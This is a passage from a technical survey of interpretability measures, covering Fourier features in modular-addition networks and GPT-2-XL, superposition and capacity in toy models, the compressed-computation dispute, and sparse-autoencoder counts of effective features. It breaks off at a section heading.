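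The IPR values and the power shares are on different scales. If a neuron has a share s of its power at one frequency, split equally between cosine and sine, and the rest is spread thinly over other frequencies, its IPR is about s²/2. Under these assumptions, an IPR of 0.43 corresponds to a power share of about 0.93, well above the 0.667 that Sager and colleagues measured with ordinary training. The networks differ in depth and modulus, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

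### The same waves in more neurons

Sager and colleagues compared two kinds of network that both add with waves but spread the work differently over their neurons. They measured this spread from the length a of each neuron's outgoing weight vector, calculating the effective number of neurons as (Σa)²/Σa². This number was about 154 of 256 neurons with ordinary training and about 254 with credit equalisation. Mean test accuracy was lower with credit equalisation, at 97.6% compared with 99.8%.

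Ordinary training concentrates the computation in fewer neurons because weight decay keeps shrinking every weight, and a neuron whose gradient is too small to offset the shrinkage drops out of use. Equalising the gradients keeps all neurons in use.

Outgoing weights alone can be misleading, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes them without affecting the output. Sager and colleagues therefore also weighted each neuron by its mean activation, and separately measured how much removing the neuron changed the right answer's score. As a fraction of the layer's width, the effective number rose from 0.34 to 0.81 with the activation weighting and from 0.42 to 0.80 with the removal measure.

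Credit equalisation spread the computation over more neurons and made each neuron more selective, raising the power share per neuron from 0.667 to 0.884. Treating a high power share per neuron as a sign of a small circuit would therefore rank these networks by size in the wrong order.

### Keeping and removing frequencies

A network may not use a frequency even if its Fourier coefficient is large, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing frequencies from their network's output scores. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the components of the five key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

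Sager and colleagues ran a similar test on the input weights of their networks. They ranked the 15 possible frequencies by power, then kept or removed the strongest ones. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen frequencies. The table gives the mean test accuracy over five random seeds.

| Change to the input weights | Ordinary training | Credit equalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 4 strongest frequencies | 57% | 42% |
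| Keep 4 random frequencies | 21% | 23% |
| Keep the 8 strongest | 97% | 86% |
| Keep 8 random | 58% | 64% |
| Remove the 4 strongest | 44% | 73% |
| Remove 4 random | 83% | 87% |
| Remove the 8 strongest | 6% | 23% |
| Remove 8 random | 44% | 50% |

The strongest frequencies matter more than random ones in both kinds of network. But eight random frequencies already give an accuracy of 58% or 64%, so the result for the eight strongest is less impressive than it would look without this control. The networks with credit equalisation also depend on more frequencies, even though their individual neurons are more selective.

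The share of variance in the output scores that the wave formula explains can also be misleading. The formula explained only 57% with ordinary training and 42% with credit equalisation, compared with 95% in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Yet with both kinds of training, the fitted formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The unexplained part of the scores can be large without changing which answer scores highest.

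Even a perfectly concentrated spectrum does not identify the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues describe networks whose scores follow

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

These scores contain the same wave as those of the standard algorithm, but the wave's strength depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b. Sager and colleagues generated artificial scores like these and found that the standard wave formula explained 81% of the scores' variance. To tell the two algorithms apart, they measured how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. Their networks had values of 0.976 to 0.990. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a network with the standard algorithm and 0.17 for one with the alternative.

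### Changes during grokking

Nanda and colleagues tracked their network's training with two further measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them. The researchers divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Loss with or without the key frequencies | Gini coefficient |
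|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | Roughly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | No sharp rise |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | Rises sharply |

The network therefore builds most of the wave algorithm well before the Gini coefficient rises sharply. The Gini coefficient depends on all the weights, so the remains of the memorised solution keep it low until weight decay removes them. Restricted and excluded loss show the change earlier, but they require knowing the key frequencies, which researchers learn from the fully trained network. The Gini coefficient and the IPR can be computed without knowing those frequencies.

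He and colleagues, who tracked the mean IPR per neuron, also divide training into three stages. In their account, all the frequencies in a neuron grow during memorisation, but at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate usually started out strong, with an output phase already close to twice its input phase. Weight decay then removes the others. From about step 10,000, weight decay is the main force and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

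Furuta and colleagues report that FFD and FCR both fall as test accuracy improves, but that FFD is more useful for addition and FCR for multiplication. A rule that uses only one of these scores to detect grokking may therefore fail on another operation.

Zhang and colleagues extended the measurement to a 48-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained to subtract modulo 97. The Gini coefficient and the IPR of its embedding stayed low during memorisation and rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. However, they applied the Fourier transform across the embedding dimensions as well as across the tokens. The order of the embedding dimensions is arbitrary, and changing it can change both scores without changing what the network computes. The values are therefore hard to interpret, although the rise is still informative.

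The effective number of neurons also falls during ordinary training. In Sager and colleagues' networks, it was 99.7% of the layer when the network had just fitted its training data and between 59% and 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%. It changed little afterwards. Both the frequencies and the neurons therefore become more concentrated during ordinary grokking, but networks trained with credit equalisation can learn the waves without losing neurons.

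### Waves in a language model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for similar waves in GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After they trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers from 0 to 260, it answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

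Multiplying the output of each attention or MLP block by the model's output embedding shows what the block contributes, as a score for every number from 0 to 520. The Fourier transform of these scores has outlying peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The component with period 2 separates even from odd numbers. All four periods fit a whole number of times into 10, so these waves carry information only about the last digit. The MLP blocks also have strong components with much longer periods, which favour numbers of roughly the right size.

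For 15 + 93, the long waves raise the scores of numbers near 108, and the short ones distinguish 108 from the numbers around it. The five strongest components of the final scores were enough to produce the right answer in this example.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered the outputs of the blocks. They called a component high-frequency if its period was about 10 or less, and low-frequency otherwise.

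| Components removed | From which blocks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.7% |
| Low-frequency | Attention | 99.1% |
| Low-frequency | MLP | 35.9% |
| Low-frequency | Both | 5.9% |
| High-frequency | Attention | 78.4% |
| High-frequency | MLP | 98.1% |
| High-frequency | Both | 27.1% |

Removing the low-frequency components from the MLP blocks led to errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Removing the high-frequency components from the attention blocks led to errors smaller than 6. The MLP blocks therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention blocks mainly help determine its last digit.

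These filters are less selective than those used on small networks. Each removes every component on one side of a cut-off, so the accuracies show that high- and low-frequency components have different functions, but not that the four peaks account for the whole effect of the high-frequency ones. Removing only the peaks, with random high frequencies removed as a control, would test that.

### What pretraining contributes

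Zhou and colleagues also trained the GPT-2-XL architecture from scratch on the addition questions. This model reached 94.44% accuracy without developing the high-frequency peaks, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A transformer of this design can therefore learn to add without developing the peaks.

They traced the difference to the embeddings of the number tokens, which already have peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 after pretraining. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. It reached 100% on each of five random seeds when the pretrained token embeddings were held fixed and all other weights started from random values.

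GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar peaks without extra training in addition, after seeing only four worked examples in the prompt. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internal activations were not available. But adding digit by digit and forgetting to carry would also produce such errors, so the mistakes alone are weak evidence that the models use waves.

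Small networks trained from scratch to add modulo p learn waves, but the much larger GPT-2-XL network trained from scratch on ordinary addition does not. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In modular addition, the numbers form a circle, and a code that only represents size fails because 112 + 1 is 0 when p is 113. In ordinary addition, a code for size gets close to the right answer, and the GPT-2-XL network mostly failed to get from there to the exact answer.

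### How far the comparison goes

Both kinds of network have periodic components that affect the answer, but the periods have different origins. For addition modulo a prime, all frequencies work equally well, and networks trained with different random seeds learn different ones. In the pretrained language models, the same periods recur, presumably because people write numbers in base ten.

The Fourier transform also suits the two tasks differently because it treats the numbers as points on a circle. This is correct for residues modulo 113, but for the numbers 0 to 520 it wrongly makes 520 and 0 neighbours, which can create apparent concentration. If a model represented numbers with an activation proportional to the number, the power at frequency k would be roughly proportional to 1/k². The top-five share would then be about 89%, higher than for the MLPs of Manir and Rupa, even though nothing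 in the representation repeats. The strong low-frequency components in GPT-2-XL may therefore be a code for size, and only the short periods are good evidence of a periodic code.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the representation of a number in three mid-sized language models as a generalised helix, with one linear component and others that are circular. They argue that the models add by combining the helices of the two inputs into one for the sum, much as small networks combine waves. This mechanism is a closer match to the modular algorithm than shared peaks in a spectrum are.

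Another difference is how much of the model the waves account for. In the small network of Nanda and colleagues, ten directions carry the waves, and removing everything else improves the network's addition. A language model has to represent names, grammar and much more in the same layers. The spectra of Zhou and colleagues cover only the scores and embeddings of number tokens, so a sharp peak there doesn't show how much of a layer's total activity is periodic. GPT-2-XL has one token for each number up to 520, but it splits longer numbers into several tokens and could handle them differently.

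The spectrum of an attention or MLP block sums the contributions of many units, so it does not show whether single neurons are specialised. A block's spectrum can have a clean peak even if each neuron mixes several periods, because the other periods can cancel in the sum. Conversely, each neuron in the network of He and colleagues has one frequency, but the layer as a whole covers all frequencies.

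In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in language models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics", which is less uniform than a set of waves. Each important neuron applies a simple rule, such as being active when an input lies in a certain range. Together, these rules explain most of the accuracy on arithmetic questions. The helix and heuristics accounts could both be correct, because neurons with simple rules could read from a helix, but they lead to different expectations for a neuron's Fourier spectrum.

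### When waves are the wrong basis

A neuron that is active only when the answer lies between 200 and 230 is clearly specialised, and it may be enough on its own to represent that range. But over the numbers 0 to 520, its power is spread across an effective number of about 12 frequencies, so a Fourier score would rate it as much less concentrated than a neuron that responds to a single frequency.

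The same problem occurs in small networks when the task changes from addition to multiplication. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so we can write a = 3ˢ and b = 3ᵗ. Then ab = 3ˢ⁺ᵗ, and multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. A network could therefore multiply using waves in the exponents. A neuron in such a network might have weight cos(2πms/112 + φ) for the number 3ˢ, where m is a fixed frequency, and weight zero for 0. This neuron has one frequency in terms of the exponents, but in the usual Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 112, its power spreads over all 56 frequencies. For most choices of m, its IPR is 3/112, or about 0.027, the same as for random weights.

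Furuta and colleagues found such a spectrum in transformers that had learned to multiply modulo 97. The networks used all frequencies about equally, and the cosine parts were larger than the sine parts. Waves in the exponents would fit this result, since they consist only of cosines when m is even. Furuta and colleagues also gave new networks fixed embeddings from trained ones. Embeddings from addition helped networks learn subtraction faster and vice versa, but they hindered multiplication. This suggests that multiplication needs a different code for the numbers, not a more distributed version of the same code.

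A low IPR is ambiguous even for modular addition. With stronger weight decay and small initial weights, Manning-Coe and colleagues obtained networks from which they could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The mean IPR of these networks was almost ten times lower, which they take as a sign that the Fourier representation was breaking down. But the networks had not necessarily become more distributed, because weights that are non-zero for only a few numbers also have a broad spectrum. With a single non-zero weight, the IPR is 0.013, half the value for random weights.

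High scores can also be misleading. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 has all its non-constant power at five periods (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2), so its top-five share is 100%, even though its activity depends on the last digit and does not look like a smooth wave. A group of such neurons could produce several of the peaks in GPT-2-XL. They would normally also produce one at 3.3, which is not among the periods that Zhou and colleagues report, so last-digit rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Separate rules for even numbers and for remainders after division by 5 would give peaks at 2, 2.5 and 5 but not at 10. Telling these possibilities apart requires spectra of single neurons as well as of whole blocks.

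## Overlap between feature directions

To find out whether a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers can compare the feature directions with one another. They start by measuring the overlap between two directions as their inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which is the cosine of the angle between them if both have length 1. This doesn't require the list of waves used for a Fourier score or the individual neurons used for a selectivity score. Rotating all the directions together leaves their inner products unchanged, so a score built from inner products does not depend on whether features line up with neurons.

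The cosine between two feature directions depends on the scale of each neuron. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but rescaling the first neuron by a factor of 10 turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. This rescaling need not change a ReLU network's output.

### A network that has to compress

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes a list f of d feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then tries to rebuild it:

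h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ, so the weights give the directions directly. Training minimises the squared error, weighted more heavily for features that the experimenter declares more important.

If only feature i is active, the network's estimate of another feature j is

ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fᵢ + bⱼ),

and the right answer is 0. When the inner product is negative and the bias is not positive, the ReLU gives exactly 0, so the overlap costs nothing. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap, though it shrinks the estimate of feature j when j is active. The trouble starts when several features are active at once and their interference adds up. The sparser the features, the less often that happens. Without the ReLU, negative interference counts as an error too, and a linear model never gains by representing more than m features.

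When five features are always active, a network trained to represent them in two dimensions gives the two most important features orthogonal directions and drops the other three. When the features are sparser, the network represents more of them, at first by placing less important features in opposite pairs. Five equally important features that are each active 5% of the time form a regular pentagon. If one of them becomes rare enough, the network drops it and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs. These changes are abrupt. In networks with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues found sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension between both features, and using the dimension only for the second feature.

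### Capacity and the limits on overlap

The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where the sum includes j = i. It is 1 if wᵢ is orthogonal to every other direction, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality and read it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. The capacities of all features add up to at most m.

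When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, capacity also measures how well a linear projection recovers a feature. Projecting h onto wᵢ gives Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ, whose squared correlation with fᵢ is Cᵢ. A capacity of 0.4 therefore means that the projection explains 40% of the feature's variance.

A simpler score is the number of features per dimension. In the toy model, a direction has a length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it does not, so Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of represented features as the sum of squared lengths, Σ‖wᵢ‖², and divide it by the number of dimensions, m. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the score stayed close to 2 over a wide range of sparsity because the networks kept representing features in opposite pairs. The estimate depends on training that produces lengths near 0 or 1, so it is uninformative for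 an SAE dictionary whose columns all have a fixed length.

Geometry limits how far apart the directions can be. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give two lower bounds. The Welch bound concerns the worst pair:

max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

The other bound concerns the total over all ordered pairs:

Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

If a set of directions reaches the bound on the total, every feature in it has capacity m/d.

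### The pentagon

Five unit directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, make a convenient check. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with inner product 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with inner product −0.809. Adding the squares gives

1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 2.5,

so each feature has capacity 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions. The total squared overlap is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5, exactly the lower bound 5 × 3/2.

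The Welch bound for five directions in two dimensions is 0.612, but the worst pair in the pentagon has an overlap of 0.809. An arrangement can therefore have the smallest possible total squared overlap even though its worst pair exceeds the bound.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each | Largest overlap | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
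| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.809 | 0.612 |

In the trained networks, feature capacities cluster at these four fractions and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features in three dimensions. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that such neat shapes are partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small shapes.

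Total capacity also doesn't show how the features share the space. If one feature lies alone on the first axis of a plane and four lie on the second, two pointing in each direction, their capacities are 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which again add up to 2.

### What can be read depends on the decoder

Capacity squares the inner products, so it does not depend on their sign, but the sign greatly affects a ReLU's output. Two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, can be stored in one dimension either in opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, or in the same direction, h = f₁ + f₂. Each feature has capacity 1/2 in both cases.

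A ReLU decoder reads the opposite code from the earlier one-neuron example almost perfectly when the features are rare. A linear decoder explains only half of the variance, because the covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), which makes their squared correlation 1/2 for every p. In the same-direction code, the two features are equally likely to be the active one when h = 1, so no decoder can explain more than half of the variance.

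The packing degree κ is the number of overlapping features per dimension that one decoder of a given type can read to within a tolerance ε. Its value therefore depends on both the decoder type and ε.

| Code for two features, p = 0.01 | Capacity of each | Best linear R² | Best R² with any decoder | κ, linear, ε = 0.1 | κ, any decoder, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
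| Same direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder also affects how rare features must be for sharing a dimension to reduce error. Shi and colleagues compare the opposite code with a code that stores f₁ perfectly and always predicts f₂ = 0. Sharing has an expected squared error of 2p² and dropping f₂ has an error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. If the decoder predicts the mean of f₂ instead of 0, the error from dropping it falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

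The pentagon works much like the opposite pair. The best linear decoder explains 40% of the variance of each feature. For rare on-off features, a ReLU that subtracts 0.309 from the projection and divides the result by 0.691 is exact whenever only one feature is active. The packing degree therefore reaches 2.5 once the features are rare enough. But overlap always makes some combinations impossible to decode. If all five features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is 0, the same as when none is active.

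In wider layers, the gap between decoders grows with the number k of features that are active together. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A decoder that searches, separately for each input, for a small set of features that would produce h needs only a width proportional to k. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors. A failed linear probe on a language model therefore rules out only one type of decoder, and the feature may still be present.

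### From the toy model to language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses overlap to explain why wider language models predict text better. The researchers began with a version of the toy model that had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and controlled superposition through weight decay. Under strong decay, the network kept about as many features as it had dimensions. Under a reversed form of decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, it kept nearly all 1,000.

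When the model kept nearly all features, its loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, unless a few features were far more common than the rest. Liu and colleagues explain this geometrically. If only feature i is active, the squared error on feature j is about ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², the squared inner product of the two features' directions. For random unit directions in m dimensions, this averages 1/m.

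Making the same measurement in a language model requires a list of features, so Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took its direction from the language-model head, the model's last weight matrix, which has one row for each token. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. Liu and colleagues scaled every row to length 1 and averaged the squared inner products over all pairs of rows. They did this for models from the OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) families, and for the four sizes of GPT-2.

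They also measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

loss = C/m^α + constant,

with one C and one α for all models and a separate constant for each combination of family and dataset.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap of token rows | Roughly 1/m, too noisy for them to fit a line |
| α in the four model families | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| α worked out from published results for the Chinchilla models | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
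| α in toy models with 10,240 features, three frequency patterns | 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 |

No row had a length near zero, and each vocabulary was much larger than the model's width. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in strong superposition and that this is an important reason why loss falls as width increases.

The agreement between the exponents is suggestive, but an exponent near 1 could have other causes. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit does not separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues also mention a competing toy model in which many units do the same job and their errors average out, so that loss falls as one over the width. They doubt that it applies to language models.

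### What the token list assumes

The overlap result is limited evidence about training, because 1/m is also close to the lowest possible value. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, random rows would have a mean squared overlap of 0.00130, and the bound on the total implies that no arrangement can get below 0.00128. Training can therefore barely reduce the average. The measurement can detect rows that bunch together, and a value near 1/m means that the rows spread over nearly all the available dimensions.

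Modular addition differs in this respect. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the output weights use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. We can treat the 113 possible answers as features, as Liu and colleagues treat tokens. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the 113 rows of output weights have a mean squared overlap of 0.092, close to 1/10 and far above 1/512. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping the same five frequencies would not change the overlap.

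The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that the result depends on what we count as a feature. If we count answers, there are 113 features in ten dimensions, with a capacity of 0.088 each, which is heavy superposition. If we count cosines and sines, there are ten features in ten dimensions, and none of them need to overlap. We know the small network's algorithm, so we can say that the cosines and sines describe what it computes. In a language model, the tokens are the only list of features that comes with names and a known length. That list does not include directions for "this text is in French" or for the subject of a sentence, and we cannot work out from the overlap of token rows how many such directions there are or how they are arranged. Liu and colleagues call their choice a "naive mapping" and suggest that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number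 of independent things in language.

In the toy model, all overlap between independent features is potential interference, but some overlap between token rows in a language model may be useful. For example, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and Liu and colleagues expect such shared contexts to pull the two words' rows together.

Finally, two models that make identical predictions can have different overlaps. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. Adding one vector v to every row of the head changes every score by ⟨v, h⟩, so the predictions stay the same. But if v is long enough, all the rows point in almost the same direction, and the mean squared overlap approaches 1. The measured value therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights training reached. Subtracting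 the average row from every row before measuring the overlaps would remove this particular ambiguity.

### Storing features and computing with them

All of these scores concern storage, in which a layer receives feature values and a decoder tries to recover them. A working network also has to compute new features from the old ones, such as whether two properties are both present, and this takes more width than storage alone.

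Shi and colleagues review proofs comparing the width needed to store features with the width needed to compute with them, for on-off features of which only a few are active at once. Storing n such features takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n. A network design of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about √(n log n) if its weights can be set to compute any chosen list of n pairwise ANDs. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features that a layer can store, but multiplies the number of ANDs that the design can handle by less than four. A network built for one particular list may need less width.

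Being able to read a computed feature from a network is also weak evidence that the network uses it. The same survey describes a proof that a linear map can read all pairwise ANDs from suitable untrained networks with random weights, provided the networks are wide enough.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A toy model with 50 neurons has been used to test whether training produces computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained it to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix first mapped the features to directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons read from that space and wrote back to it, and a residual connection added the original input to their output.

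A naive solution is to give 50 features one neuron each and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so this solution has an average error of 1/12, or 0.083, per feature. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because their network's solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks that compute pairwise ANDs, adds that the two are hard to distinguish in earlier toy models, because those models' hidden layers are smaller than their inputs.

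Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to overlap between the random directions. Because those directions are not exactly orthogonal, the residual connection leaks a little of each feature into the others. They showed that the task is equivalent to training a plain one-layer network on the target

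y = ReLU(f) + Mf,

where M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, but that was enough to change the result.

1. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs.
2. A network trained with M returned to the naive loss as soon as they trained it further without M.
3. The advantage grew with the size of the entries in M up to about 0.03, then shrank again.
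4. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M is strongest.

This is good evidence that the advantage came from fitting the leak, but the explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M, and these beat the naive solution but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single training runs.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the leak and changed how training penalises errors. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers on this model, so the dispute is largely one group of researchers correcting its own results.

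Training with squared error again produced the naive solution, but training with the fourth power of the error produced a network that computed all 100 functions about equally well. The change makes sense because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One large error adds as much to the loss as four errors of half the size under squared error, and as much as sixteen under the fourth power.

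The standard deviation of the error per feature, divided by the mean error, measures how evenly the network treats the features. This ratio is 1 if half of the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with the five higher powers of the error tested, from 2.5 to 8.

Features share neurons. Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons to which it has large positive weights, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights approximate a linear inverse of the input weights. When the experimenters moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword neurons, the network's largest output switched to that other feature in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and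 a scale for the output.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained with the fourth power | 1 |
| Codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Half the features exact, constant offset for the rest | About 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | About 28 |
| Random weights | About 56 |

This is much stronger evidence than a loss below the naive baseline, because it includes a mechanism and an intervention that confirms it. However, the outputs are not exact. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where a perfect ReLU would have a slope of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also cannot yet explain all the variation in the weights.

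Capacity would have been a misleading measure in this dispute. If every codeword has five neurons, every neuron belongs to ten codewords, and no two codewords share more than one neuron, then each feature overlaps with 45 others, with a cosine of 1/5. Its capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 45/25), or about 0.36, and the 100 capacities add up to about 36. In the naive solution, 50 features each have a capacity of 1, so the total is 50, the maximum for 50 neurons. Ranking the networks by total capacity would therefore favour the naive solution, even though it computes half as many functions.

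It remains open whether language models compute this way. They are trained to predict the next token, not to minimise the fourth power of an error, and nobody has a list of the functions their layers should compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) frames the dispute as being about which kind of decoder a trained network's features are suited to. It also cites experiments that perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction for specific features. Some theoretical constructions rely on such correction to stop interference from building up over many layers. Finding it would therefore be consistent with computation in superposition, but would not show how many functions a layer computes.

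## Counting effective features with sparse autoencoders

Measuring capacity or overlap requires a list of features. For a language model, the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can serve as this list instead of the vocabulary. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs to estimate how many features a layer holds per neuron. They found almost no superposition in algorithmic networks and a great deal in a language model.

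### Effective features per neuron

The measurement has five steps.

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the layer's N activations for each input.
2. Train an SAE with D latents on these activation vectors. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents, so a larger λ gives a sparser code.
3. Add up each latent over all inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives the shares p₁, …, p_D.
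4. Compute the number of effective features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
5. Divide by the width to get ψ = F/N.

F is the exponential of the entropy, so it lies between 1 and the number of latents. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference. A ψ above 1 then means the layer is in superposition. Bereska and colleagues rejected an effective number based on variance along principal components because it could never exceed N.

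They base their interpretation on the same coding theorem as their choice of entropy, but the theorem concerns symbols sent one at a time. In a layer of neurons, several latents can be active at once, at different strengths, and the next layer has to read them from directions in activation space. The theorem therefore does not convert F into a number of neurons, and F can be far too low or far too high as an estimate of that number.

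### Two counterexamples

Both of the following cases are reasoning, not experiments, and both assume an SAE that reconstructs the activations perfectly.

In the first, 100 on-off features share 10 dimensions. One feature is active on every input and has a dimension to itself. The other 99 share the remaining nine dimensions, and no two of these features are ever active together. A decoder can read each of the 99 exactly by projecting onto its direction and subtracting a threshold, as with the pentagon. That makes 11 readable features per dimension, and all 99 would count toward the packing degree that Shi and colleagues define.

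Suppose the first feature accounts for 90% of the total activation and the others share the remaining 10% equally. Then

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/99) ≈ 0.095 + 0.690 = 0.785,

so F is about 2.2 and ψ about 0.22. The score suggests that three neurons would be plenty, but 100 features need 100 dimensions if none of their directions are to overlap. If all the features had equal shares, F would be 100 and ψ would be 10.

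Bereska and colleagues present this discounting as an advantage. They give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features that needs only 50 effective ones because most are rarely active. F is a reasonable way to describe how a layer's activation is distributed across features, but it is an awkward measure of superposition because the rare features it counts least are the ones that can share dimensions with the least interference.

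The second case has one dimension and one feature, which is positive as often as it is negative. The latents of a ReLU SAE cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two, z₁ = ReLU(h) and z₂ = ReLU(−h), to rebuild the activation as h = z₁ − z₂. Each latent has half of the total, so F = 2 and ψ = 2 even though there is only one feature. A layer with any number of such features has the same ψ if they are orthogonal.

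The code h = f₁ − f₂, which actually stores two features in one dimension, produces the same two latents. If f₁ and f₂ are equally common, it also gets the same score, so ψ cannot distinguish one signed feature from two opposite ones. This problem does not arise for neurons after a ReLU, which are never negative, but it does for the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and for the residual stream, the running total of those outputs that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

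Periodic features can raise ψ much further. A network that adds modulo 53 may place the numbers on a two-dimensional circle for each frequency. Four latents can rebuild one circle, using the positive and negative parts of the cosine and sine, which gives ψ = 2. An SAE with one latent for each of the 53 numbers can also rebuild it, giving F = 53 and ψ = 26.5. The sparsity penalty is lower for the larger set if all dictionary columns have length 1, because the latents then sum to 1 per input, compared with about 1.27 for the set of four.

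### Tests on toy models

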